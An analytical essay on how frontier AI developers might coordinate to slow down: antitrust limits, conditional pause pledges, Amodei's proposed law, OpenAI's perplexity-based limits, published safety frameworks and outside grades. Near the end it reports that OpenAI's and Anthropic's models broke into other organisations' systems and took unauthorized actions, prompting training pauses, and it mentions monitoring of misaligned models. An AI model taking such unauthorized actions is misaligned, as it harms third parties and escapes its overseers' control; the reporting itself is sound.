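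A company will not slow down in response to a rival's call for restraint if it thinks the rival only wants rules that shut others out. Alexander (2026) argues against this suspicion in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics without company ties, in which over half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power. He also notes that several company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies. This suggests the fear is sincere, though a sincere company might still favour rules that suit it.

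### What competition law allows

The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids American companies to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. When rivals agree to limit output, courts usually condemn the agreement without considering any justification for it, and a pact to train no stronger model before 2028 might look like such an agreement.

Safety is a weak defence for an agreement that restricts competition. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had forbidden its members to compete on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings, but the court refused to accept that competition itself was unreasonable. European Union law forbids similar agreements but exempts some that bring technical progress and give consumers a fair share of the benefit, if they restrict competition no more than necessary and don't eliminate it.

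American antitrust law still leaves companies plenty of options. Any of them can slow down on its own. Rivals can generally lobby together for a law that would bind them all, and they can usually develop safety tests through an open standards body. Agreeing on when to build models is legally riskier than agreeing on how to test them. A company takes some risk even by publicly offering to slow down if a rival does, because the Federal Trade Commission has pursued companies for inviting rivals to collude. A company could ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge a particular plan, or ask Congress for an exemption.

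### Slowing down alone

In late 2026 commentators argued over whether a developer, or an employee, should stop work and tell the world why. They called this SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, defended it, arguing that people need a very good reason to keep building something that might kill everyone. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) thinks the duty to stop is unconditional. He writes in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that anyone on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay or avoid it, whatever others do.

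Scott Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027*, supports a global pause but opposed a campaign focused only on stopping AI development. He wanted to leave room for a fallback called Plan C, in which the more careful companies build dangerous AI as early as they can, use their lead to make it safe, and release it just before less careful rivals would overtake them. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, replied in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) that this is effectively the same as openly racing to dominate the world, because in both cases people who consider themselves the good guys accelerate. He claimed only medium confidence in his argument.

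Whether Plan C would reduce the danger depends on how much danger racing adds. Suppose that the chance of catastrophe is 10% if the careful company wins and 20% if its rival does, and that racing raises the careful company's chance of winning from 30% to 60%. That alone would lower the overall risk from 17% to 14%. But a faster race also leaves less time for safety work. If the lost time adds 2 percentage points whoever wins, the risk is 16% and racing still helps. If it adds 5 points, the risk is 19%, which is higher than if the careful company had not raced.

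These figures are invented, and a company's leaders have a motive to choose flattering ones. Plan C also requires a lead long enough to use. In AI Futures' *AI 2040*, Thomas Larsen and five colleagues do not expect the winner of the race to have much of a lead, or to slow down alone to reduce the risk.

OpenAI's pause in September 2026 is some evidence that a company can slow down without losing its competitive position. OpenAI says the pause had "a real competitive cost", but it released a new flagship model in November. A pause of a few weeks is weak evidence about the effects of one lasting years, during which a rival could build several generations of models.

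A company can also take back a promise it made alone, and some developers have weakened theirs. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) makes a very general promise. He believes Anthropic can build AI safely and writes that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Mowshowitz objects that Amodei doesn't explain why he believes this or how he would find out he was wrong. Amodei could strengthen the promise by naming the test results that would change his mind.

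### Slowing down if others do

A conditional pledge is a promise to slow or stop only if competitors do the same. It suits a situation where one fast company could cause the disaster alone, because each company then wants to be careful as long as the others are. The companies mainly need to see what the others are doing. In a prisoner's dilemma, each company would gain by cheating even if the others kept the pledge, so someone would also have to punish cheating.

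A developer that promises to slow down only if every competitor in the world does has promised almost nothing, because a single publisher of open models could release it from that promise by refusing to slow down. A more useful pledge would name the few rivals that matter, define what counts as slowing down and set a deadline for answering a rival's offer.

Häggström complains that Amodei wants pauses of 60 to 90 days but won't adopt them without guarantees that OpenAI and other competitors will do the same. Häggström is right if a company can reduce the danger by slowing down on its own. Slowing down would achieve nothing if a rival were certain to cause the same disaster just as soon, but no company can be certain of that. A company that takes extinction seriously should hold back even for a small chance that doing so would help.

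Alexander has asked Amodei to clarify his position on a pause, and Mowshowitz repeats the request. Amodei calls stopping "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build AI first, because AI has great benefits and because he thinks it can be safe. Only the first reason is about competition. If he would support an indefinite pause that included every relevant country and company, he would lose little by saying so, and his rivals would learn something about what he would agree to. If he wouldn't support one, competition isn't his main reason for continuing to build AI.

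### The race to the top

Anthropic's answer to competition is what Amodei calls a "race to the top". Anthropic publishes its safety methods so that others can copy them, and tries to show that responsible practices attract staff and customers. Amodei asks new recruits who turned down other companies to tell those companies which practice made them choose Anthropic. He reports that once a few recruits have done so, the companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

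If this works, careful companies are less exposed, because their caution wins them people and business. OpenAI, for example, matched Anthropic's promise to give outside evaluators the kind of access an employee has. Mowshowitz welcomes both promises but reports that neither company has given evaluators quite that much access, partly because both companies have trade secrets to protect.

Amodei admits that the strategy works best for the leading company, but that a company that stays in the lead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz is more critical. He thinks Anthropic's example encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better practices, and that even the company's best practices are badly inadequate. He also points out that job candidates may exaggerate how much a practice mattered to them because they want to fit in at Anthropic.

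The race to the top probably works best for practices that require a company to give up little compared with the staff and customers it gains. It is less likely to make a rival sacrifice months of progress.

### A shared limit

On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree on limits to their models' capabilities. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026), developers would promise not to cross a limit until they reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. His example was a successor to the monitors that read the reasoning a model writes before it answers.

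Pachocki wants to base the limits partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of one. Log-perplexity is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A lower score is better. Pachocki published scores for OpenAI's models on the company's own computer code, which it had kept out of their training. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* describes what the models could do at each level:

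| Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | Model or ability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5, fluent conversation |
| 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4, reliable step-by-step reasoning |
| 0.76 | 47% | Models begin solving long-open mathematics problems |
| 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% | OpenAI expects further transformative abilities |

The probabilities are geometric means, and they assume that OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual.

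A shared measure would help companies trust each other, because each could see how close the others were to the limit. Microsoft soon published a score of 0.819 for one of its models. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that this score is comparable with OpenAI's because Microsoft used the same test data and the same method of dividing text into tokens. He calls on Anthropic to publish too, but acknowledges that securities rules might prevent this until December 14 because the company had just listed its shares.

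Perplexity also measures only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Mowshowitz points out that the scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, although the models became far more capable. Most of that progress came from later training and from teaching models to reason before answering. A limit based on perplexity alone would have missed it, and a company near the limit could move its effort into the stages that the limit doesn't cover. Pachocki acknowledged that reasoning can raise a model's abilities without changing its perplexity, and wanted to use other measurements as well.

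He did not suggest a number or a date for the first limit. Mint reports that Sam Altman backed the proposal anyway. On November 30, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, repeated it in the essay *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed limits on how intelligent superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improved. To pass each limit, a company would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient. For the first, it would mainly have to show that people could still monitor the model. Their stated aim is to let progress continue without penalising the more cautious companies.

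But Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that OpenAI's plan has no role for government and no means of enforcement. A company that refused to join could overtake those that did. If the signatories agreed to hold back, they might also be sued under competition law.

### A law that binds every developer

Amodei published his own proposal the same day. He wants a law that would apply only to frontier companies and rest on five principles, which Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* sets out:

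1. Companies would assess the risks of a frontier model when they began to train it or use it internally, as well as when they released it.
2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models, and regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use.
3. Evaluators would work inside every frontier company, much as bank supervisors do.
4. After training a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve its successors' abilities.
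5. A qualified agency would set capability thresholds and block models that crossed them without matching safeguards.

A law changes the companies' incentives directly. In the first version of the example, with *d* at 0.4, going fast gains a company 0.6, so a penalty worth more than that would make being careful the better choice for both. Obeying a law also isn't conspiring with rivals, so competition law would not prohibit it.

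Parekh thinks the second and fifth principles together come close to a licence to train a model. Amodei would also let states pass stricter laws, and he would keep companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness even if they followed the rules. Mowshowitz supports him on both points but doubts that anyone could design a required risk report that a determined company couldn't easily game.

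Amodei wants the waiting period to prevent fully automated self-improvement. A company could still use the new model for safety work during the wait. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Amodei said the wait could grow over time.

Critics argue that even the longer wait would gain too little time. Amodei had hoped that pacing might gain "an extra year or two". Häggström generously assumes that AI is six generations from escaping human control and that each 14-day wait stops all progress, which gives a delay of 6 × 14 = 84 days. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by only 37 days, and a 60-day wait by 126. The delays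 are short because researchers can keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

These estimates do not cover his whole proposal. Regulators could lengthen the wait substantially or use the fifth principle to block a model altogether, so the law's effect would depend heavily on thresholds that Amodei leaves to the agency.

Some critics doubt that any agency could set them well. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project think nobody can reliably tell how dangerous a future model will be. They fear that companies would carry on as before, but with official approval. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders would go further than Amodei, with a bill that would ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI development until Congress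 had passed comprehensive rules.

Charlie Bullock of LawAI agrees with much of Amodei's essay but doubts that Anthropic will fight for the law it describes, though Amodei has promised to make passing such a law one of his top priorities. Bullock says the only federal bill Anthropic has supported, an industry draft from October, would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a dangerous model only if catastrophe were imminent. He suggests that someone write the strong bill Amodei describes and publicly ask Anthropic whether it supports that bill. A company that blames competition for its speed should be willing to support a law that also slows its rivals.

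Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027. In *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, Stanton (2026) expects them to try to pass a bill. President Trump, who has dismissed calls for regulation, could veto it. Developers therefore can't count on a federal law in time for their next models.

### A deal between countries

An American law would not bind a Chinese developer. *AI 2040* describes a wider agreement, called Plan A, in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a reckless race, and countries delay superintelligence until 2040. Developers publish all their AI research so that governments can see what is happening, and dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. The countries also deliberately establish "mutually assured compute destruction", in which each could destroy the others' AI computing power.

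AI Futures recommends this deal rather than predicting it. The deal would address competition more thoroughly than any company's pledge could, because a developer that slowed down would know that its foreign rivals had too. It would also require far more of governments, which would have to detect secret AI projects and trust one another not to start a war over a false alarm. Publishing the research could make the problem worse if the deal later collapsed, because many more developers would know how to build dangerous systems.

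The date may also be too late, since Lifland, who helped write *AI 2040*, now thinks superhuman AI researchers are likely in 2027. A company can support a treaty even though it cannot sign one, and it can help develop ways for countries to check each other's data centres.

### What the law already requires

Some developers already have a legal duty to plan. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risks, secure their models and respond to incidents. The law also covers risks from models that a company uses only internally. Business Standard notes that New York's RAISE Act requires frameworks and incident reports, and that the European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce their risks.

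| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |
| Main planning duty | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Assess and reduce systemic risks, and test models against attack |
| Serious incidents | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Report within 72 hours | Report without undue delay |
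| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The whistleblower protections in Illinois's SB 315 give regulators a better chance of learning when a developer ignores its own plan.

For a company with revenue of $50 billion, California's largest fine for a single violation equals about 11 minutes of revenue, while the European Union's could reach $1.5 billion. The American fines are too small to change the decision of a company that expects to gain billions by moving fast. The laws may do more to build trust among competitors, because each company can read its rivals' frameworks and knows that those rivals are legally required to follow them.

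A developer can still meet California's requirement with a modest framework and can later change it if it publishes its reasons. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic wrote one document to comply with SB 53 and kept its more important safety policy separate. None of these laws limits how quickly a company may use AI to improve AI.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence goes further than the state laws in some respects, but no court can enforce it. Trump, who called it "morally binding", signed it on September 29, 2026, with the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee.

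The accord gives the signatories a starting point for common standards, and Altman has suggested discussing perplexity under it. It also includes Nvidia, whose chips most of the others need. But it sets no penalty for companies that violate it, and it doesn't bind DeepSeek or other Chinese developers. A president's signature also doesn't suspend the Sherman Act, so companies that wanted to use the accord to agree on a slowdown would still need legal advice, and perhaps an exemption from Congress.

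## What companies have planned and what they have done

California requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but a company can write a framework that lets it do almost anything when a danger arises. Outsiders therefore need a way to tell whether a framework is a plan or only a statement of good intentions.

### A test for a plan

Suppose a developer adopted a rule about model theft. If testers it has hired manage to copy a model's weights, the head of security will halt that model's training until a second team has tried and failed. An outside auditor will publish the dates of both attempts, and the company accepts that it may lose three months. The rule has six parts:

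1. The danger: someone steals the model.
2. The trigger: the hired testers copy the weights.
3. The action: training stops.
4. The person with authority: the head of security.
5. The evidence outsiders can check: the auditor's dates.
6. The cost accepted: up to three months.

If a plan has no trigger, directors can always decide that the time to act hasn't come. If nobody has authority to act on it, an engineer who sees the trigger may not know whom to tell, and the decision will probably fall to the executives under the most pressure to carry on. Stating the cost of a halt is useful because a company that has never worked it out may discover in the emergency that it isn't willing to pay.

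Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, argued against demanding so much at the start. He compared companies' early commitments to a "minimum viable product", a rough first version released to find and fix faults. Research on AI risk might take decades to mature, so he preferred vague commitments now to polished ones later. He suggested that critics worry less about missing rigour and more about how often companies revise their commitments and whether they settle the questions they left open. Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president and later joined the company, but his argument applies to any developer. Gaps in a plan from 2023 or 2024 are acceptable under his argument if later versions start to fill them.

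### Four planning documents

OpenAI's 2018 Charter promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start assisting it. The company worried that the last stage of AGI development might become a race that left no time for safety. It would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

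OpenAI's promise specifies a danger, a trigger and an action, and a company that stopped competing would give up much of its business. But the promise doesn't specify who would decide, and OpenAI alone would judge how close the rival was to AGI and whether it was careful enough to deserve help. By late 2026, Shane Legg of Google DeepMind thought AGI more likely than not by 2028, and OpenAI was still competing with all its rivals. OpenAI could reply that the trigger concerns a single project, and that nobody knows which one will succeed first.

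Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which Rohin Shah and colleagues published in April 2025, sorts severe harms into four kinds: misuse by people, misalignment (an AI knowingly acting against its developers' intentions), mistakes, and structural harms that arise from many people and systems interacting. It deals mainly with the first two. To limit misuse, it recommends testing models for dangerous abilities, securing their weights and restricting who can use those abilities. To address misalignment, it proposes that developers train the model well, with AI helping people to judge its answers, and also monitor and restrict it in case the training fails.

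Shah and colleagues thought powerful AI could plausibly arrive by 2030, but they favored an "anytime" approach, with measures that the company could put in place quickly whenever it needed them. They also assumed that AI's abilities would grow roughly in step with the computing power and research effort behind them. If that holds, engineers can test a safeguard on a fairly harmless model before they need it on a dangerous one. If progress came in a sudden leap, those tests might come too late.

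The paper describes dangers and actions in detail, but it is a research programme and doesn't commit Google to stopping at any point. The company sets out what would trigger action in a separate document, its Frontier Safety Framework. According to the Future of Life Institute, Google DeepMind has extended that framework to cover manipulation, misalignment and models used internally, but it is unclear which body in the company could halt a release without the executives' consent.

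Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. In it, the company set out levels of dangerous ability, matched each one with safeguards, and promised to pause training if the safeguards were not ready. Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, dropped that promise. Anthropic now plans to hold back alone only if it has a significant lead over its competitors. The company said the revision committed it to more openness about its plans and risks, and separated what it could do alone from what it recommends to the whole industry, according to a statement quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Rolls Back AI Safety Pledge*.

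Under the new version, Anthropic now publishes reports on the risks of its models. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, finds such reports valuable because they often reveal things that embarrass the company that wrote them. But the new version no longer includes a rule that requires Anthropic to stop if a report reveals something alarming.

OpenAI published its most general plan, *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026), on June 8, 2026. The plan set three goals: to build an automated AI researcher, to speed up the economy and to give everyone on Earth a "personal AGI". Altman and Pachocki expected that by March 2028 AI systems might be doing a significant fraction of OpenAI's research alongside its staff. They argued that the company needs such systems to make enough progress on alignment, getting AI to pursue the goals its makers intend. (The plan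 also appeared as "Built to benefit everyone: our plan", the title given in NDTV's *OpenAI Outlines Vision To Ensure Artificial General Intelligence Benefits Everyone Equally*.)

The two main dangers Altman and Pachocki name are that a few companies or governments will gain too much power and that people will lose control of AI. They also write that automating everything would be dangerous. But for the hardest decision, they look to an international organisation that could coordinate a slowdown "when needed" and doesn't exist yet. They don't say what OpenAI would do if there were still no such organisation by March 2028. Their first goal would also bring recursive self-improvement closer, so a plan that relies on automated researchers to solve alignment especially needs a rule for halting them.

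| Part of the test | OpenAI Charter, 2018 | Google DeepMind paper, 2025 | Anthropic policy 3.0, 2026 | OpenAI plan, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danger | A race with no time for safety | Misuse and misalignment | Catastrophic misuse and loss of control | Concentrated power and loss of control |
| Trigger | A careful rival is likely to reach AGI within two years | In a separate framework | Serious risk, combined with a significant lead | None |
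| Action | Help the rival | Safety research, monitoring and limits on access | Delay development | Slow down through an international body |
| Authority | Nobody named | Nobody named | Company leaders | A body that doesn't exist yet |
| Evidence | None promised | Published research | Published risk reports | None promised |
| Cost accepted | Most of the business | Not stated | Part of a lead, but not the lead itself | Not stated |

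OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has more specific rules. The April 2025 version requires the company to halt development of a model that can fully automate AI research until it has specified adequate safeguards. One sign of that ability would be achieving a generation's worth of progress five times as fast as in 2024, sustained for several months. METR estimated the acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026 at 1.9 times. The two measures differ, but they suggest that AI could greatly speed up a laboratory's research before this rule required a halt.

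Another weakness of the framework is that OpenAI's executives can override the recommendations of its Safety Advisory Group. The Future of Life Institute wants OpenAI to remove that power. The directors of the charity that controls OpenAI's business could in principle overrule the executives, but they would first have to learn that the executives had ignored the group's advice.

### Developers with less to show

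At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below limits they had set. The signers included Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI, the Chinese developer Z.ai (then called Zhipu) and the French developer Mistral. The Future of Life Institute reports that by June 2026, Z.ai had published no framework and Mistral still lacked a full one.

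Meta's framework describes risks in some detail and covers loss of control, but the institute wants measurable thresholds and a way to audit whether the company follows the framework. xAI has thresholds, but the institute found no procedure that links crossing one to a decision about release, and no evidence of a meaningful safety team.

The institute found no published framework at Alibaba Cloud or DeepSeek either. Chinese developers work under government rules that cover some of the same issues, and the institute's reviewers took those rules into account. But one criticism of Z.ai was that leaving everything to the government amounts to "complete passivity" about highly advanced AI. Cumming (2025) notes in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* that Z.ai's chief executive has nonetheless signed the institute's 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence.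 Chen Deli of DeepSeek has said that technology companies should be guardians of humanity, but DeepSeek hasn't published even a list of the AI abilities that would worry it.

### How outside reviewers graded them

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index for summer 2026 covers nine companies. Seven reviewers, including Stuart Russell, graded them on 37 indicators in six domains, using evidence up to June 3. Existential safety is the domain closest to planning for transformative AI. It covers a company's strategy for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, its monitoring of models in internal use, its safety research and its support for outside researchers.

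The institute published two editions in 2025, in July and December. The overall grades from all three editions, with two domain grades from the latest, are:

| Company | Overall, July 2025 | Overall, December 2025 | Overall, summer 2026 | Safety frameworks, summer 2026 | Existential safety, summer 2026 | Answered the 2026 survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | C+ | B− | D+ | Yes |
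| OpenAI | C | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C− | C | C | C | D | Yes |
| Meta | D | D | D+ | C− | F | Yes |
| Z.ai | F | D | D− | D− | F | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not graded | D− | D− | D− | F | No |
| xAI | D | D | F | D | F | No |
| DeepSeek | F | D | F | F | F | No |
| Mistral | Not graded | Not graded | F | F | F | No |

The index's written summary says that no company exceeds C− for existential safety, but the highest grade in its table is D+, up slightly from D in both 2025 editions. Over the year, overall grades rose for Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai and fell for xAI. Reviewers grade against fixed standards, so these results suggest that safety practices changed little while the models became far more capable.

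Small changes in the grades mean very little. OpenAI fell from C+ to C between the last two editions, but its latest score of 2.28 was 0.02 short of a C+. The overall grade is also a poor measure of preparation for transformative AI, because it averages all six domains. If Anthropic's grade for existential safety dropped to F, its overall grade would still be C+.

Commenting on the December edition, Russell wanted proof that developers could reduce the yearly risk of losing control to one in a hundred million, in line with requirements for nuclear reactors. Instead, he wrote, they admit that the risk could be one in ten or even one in three, and they can neither justify nor improve those figures. His complaint applies to the systems the companies are training now. Nobody can yet prove that the risk is that low for a machine that hasn't been designed, but engineers do have to estimate a reactor's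 risk before they run it.

The index has limits that its publisher mostly acknowledges. Reviewers rely on public documents and survey answers, which they can't check. They could not grade what companies spend on protecting model weights, because companies rarely disclose it. The five companies that answered the survey took the top five places. This may be because careful companies are more willing to answer, but the others may also do safety work that reviewers never saw. Each reviewer decided how much weight to give each indicator, and some did not grade every domain.

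The institute campaigns for restraint, and this affects what it measures. Two of the ten indicators for information sharing are whether a company completed the institute's survey and whether it endorsed the 2025 statement against superintelligence. A company that thinks the statement is mistaken could lose marks for saying so. The poor results for existential safety don't depend on those two indicators, because existential safety is a separate domain. But the reviewers include prominent advocates of stricter controls, and a panel of sceptics such as Andrew Ng might have graded more leniently.

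### Weaker promises to pause

The index also reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally when a model approaches a danger line. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. OpenAI's April 2025 framework, for example, lets the company relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. One reviewer called this a "moving goalpost".

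Anthropic's reversal attracted the most attention because the company had made the promise part of its identity. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, defended the change in a TIME interview quoted by Futurism. He said it "wouldn't actually help anyone" for Anthropic to stop training, and that promises by one company made little sense with competitors "blazing ahead". But Anthropic already had competitors in 2023, when it made the promise that staff, customers and officials relied on, so the main difficulty with keeping it was foreseeable.

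*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* agrees that Anthropic should not stop merely because it once "accidentally promised some dumb things", but describes the change as the end of an experiment in voluntary self-government. Outsiders now have to trust the company to make good decisions at the time. Chris Painter, METR's policy director, took the change as evidence that Anthropic thinks its safety plans need "triage", because methods for assessing and reducing risk are not keeping up with the models.

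Karnofsky's defence of early commitments allows for revision, so the change alone doesn't prove bad faith. A company that finds a rule unworkable should say so publicly and replace it, as Anthropic did. But the old rule committed the company to specific actions, while much of the new one covers what it will publish. The kind of revision Karnofsky hoped for would have kept an action and defined its trigger more precisely.

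Voluntary promises also made it easier to regulate companies, whether or not companies kept them. Once several developers had published safety frameworks, lawmakers could require frameworks without seeming to ask for the impossible, and SB 53 did so in 2025. A company can still revise its framework under that law, but it must have one.

Enterprise AI World points out that Anthropic changed its policy on when to pause training while Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth was pressing it to relax its safeguards, though that dispute was about military use of its models. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic refused to allow unrestricted use because of concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and it lost the contract. The company was therefore willing to lose a contract over one principle around the time it gave up another. It could keep its limits on military use without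 help from competitors, though a competitor could still take the contract.

In June 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each endorsed having the option to slow or pause frontier development, and Demis Hassabis had already said he would support a pause. The institute notes that every offer depended on several well-funded companies in several countries stopping together, on terms each could verify. None of the offers specified what would start a pause, what would end it or who would settle disputes. They include a danger and an action but almost nothing else in the test.

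### OpenAI's safety teams

How a company assigns its staff can be better evidence of its planning than its essays, because it shows who has time to work on a problem. In July 2023 OpenAI created a Superalignment team to work out within four years how to control AI much smarter than people. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. This was an unusually clear commitment, but outsiders could not check whether the company kept it. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024 after its two leaders left, and *Fortune* reported that month, citing unnamed sources, that the team had never received the promised share. One of the leaders, Jan Leike, said that safety had taken second place to "shiny products".

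OpenAI later dissolved two more teams, AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment, according to Adnkronos' *OpenAI scioglie il team che si occupa delle IA ribelli*. Miles Brundage, who led the AGI readiness work and had earlier written about cooperation between developers, left in October 2024, writing that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier laboratory was ready for AGI.

It is less clear what happened to OpenAI's Preparedness team, which assessed whether the company's models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain those risks. In August 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July, a few weeks after its models attacked Hugging Face. A spokesperson replied, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." According to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026), the spokesperson added that the leaders for cybersecurity,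 for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety.

The two accounts agree on more than the headlines suggest. OpenAI does not dispute that senior staff in existing teams now handle particular risks such as biology and cybersecurity (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Nobody appears to have lost a job. The accounts differ on whether a team still exists if specialists in several places do its work. Constantin's article first relied on the *Financial Times* alone, and in a note added later, its outlet admits that it should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing. The *Financial Times* has not withdrawn its report.

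The new arrangement might work well, because a biologist who sits with the engineers building a model may notice a problem sooner than one in a separate department. But a dangerous model may combine several abilities, and a team responsible for all of them is more likely to notice the combination. Jain now has to notice such combinations, and OpenAI didn't publicly name her as the responsible executive until reporters asked. The team's former leader, Dylan Scandinaro, now works on recursive self-improvement at OpenAI, which suggests that the company takes at least that danger seriously.

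Three people with safety or ethics roles had recently left, including the safety leader Johannes Heidecke. ETV Bharat's report also lists departures among sales and operations executives, so the exits may reflect general upheaval before a planned share sale more than a weaker commitment to safety. Even then, the upheaval is a problem for planning, because a rule that gives a particular official the power to halt training is less reliable if the official changes every few months.

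### Pauses after accidents

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training in 2026 after their models broke into other organisations' systems. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's pause lasted several weeks and affected unreleased models. The company used the time to strengthen its test environments and install monitoring of models as they run.

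Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic moved around 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and that product teams stopped developing new features. The company had about 5,300 employees at the end of September, so it moved nearly 3% of its staff. This sacrificed product development, and outsiders could see part of that sacrifice because new features stopped appearing.

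These pauses show that a frontier developer can stop some of its work. They are weaker evidence of planning, because each was a response to an accident. A company that stops only after accidents is relying on the first serious one being small enough to learn from.

### Anthropic's delayed model

On November 30, 2026, Dario Amodei announced another delay at Anthropic. The company had moved the start of pretraining (the first stage of training) for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. He said this was to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that he also said no security incident, or credible concern about one, had caused the delay.

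Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Anthropic postponed pretraining its next AI model by at least six weeks. The company had also moved several dozen technical staff to safety and related work, mainly from the teams that train and run its models, and was moving more than 100 others. It had begun requiring staff to train and run its most sensitive models only on computers with tightly restricted access, and was reviewing its training data and the tasks it uses to reward models. Smaller research projects continued, and Anthropic said it would postpone pretraining again if the improvements were not good enough by January.

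The delay was not news to anyone who had read the prospectus for Anthropic's share sale:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| September 12 | Amodei calls for the industry to pace the frontier |
| September 22 | Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5 |
| October 26 | The public prospectus discloses a delay of "more than a month" |
| November 9 | Anthropic releases Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 |
| November 19 | The shares begin trading |
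| November 30 | Amodei describes a delay of at least six weeks, from November to January |

The dates are consistent, since six weeks is more than a month and a company that planned to start in November could easily have decided on a delay before October 26. NDTV headlined its report *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*, but Anthropic had only postponed a run that it had not yet begun. The stated reasons differ slightly. NDTV reports that the prospectus mentioned the theft of model weights and intellectual property, while the essay also cited alignment. Anthropic may have found more to do in November, or it may have told investors only the reason that seemed most relevant to them.

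Anthropic had also promised much of the delay but not yet carried it out when Amodei described it. By November 30, less than half of the time until January had passed, whichever day in November Anthropic had originally chosen.

On the six-part test, Anthropic names two dangers, stolen weights and poor alignment, and the action is clear. The trigger is missing, because Anthropic has not published a measure of security that the model had to meet before November and didn't. It has not published a standard for starting in January either, so an employee who thought that was too early would have none to cite. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a software developer's blog post, complains that Anthropic alone decides when the work is good enough.

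Tech Trenches is most critical of the evidence. It argues that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see the day when training begins, so the company's own documents are the only source for both. This is correct about the exact dates, but the post also accepts that Anthropic did move something, because a false statement in a prospectus can bring serious legal trouble. The filing is therefore fairly good evidence that a delay took place, and much weaker evidence of its length. It can't show whether the company would have been ready in November anyway.

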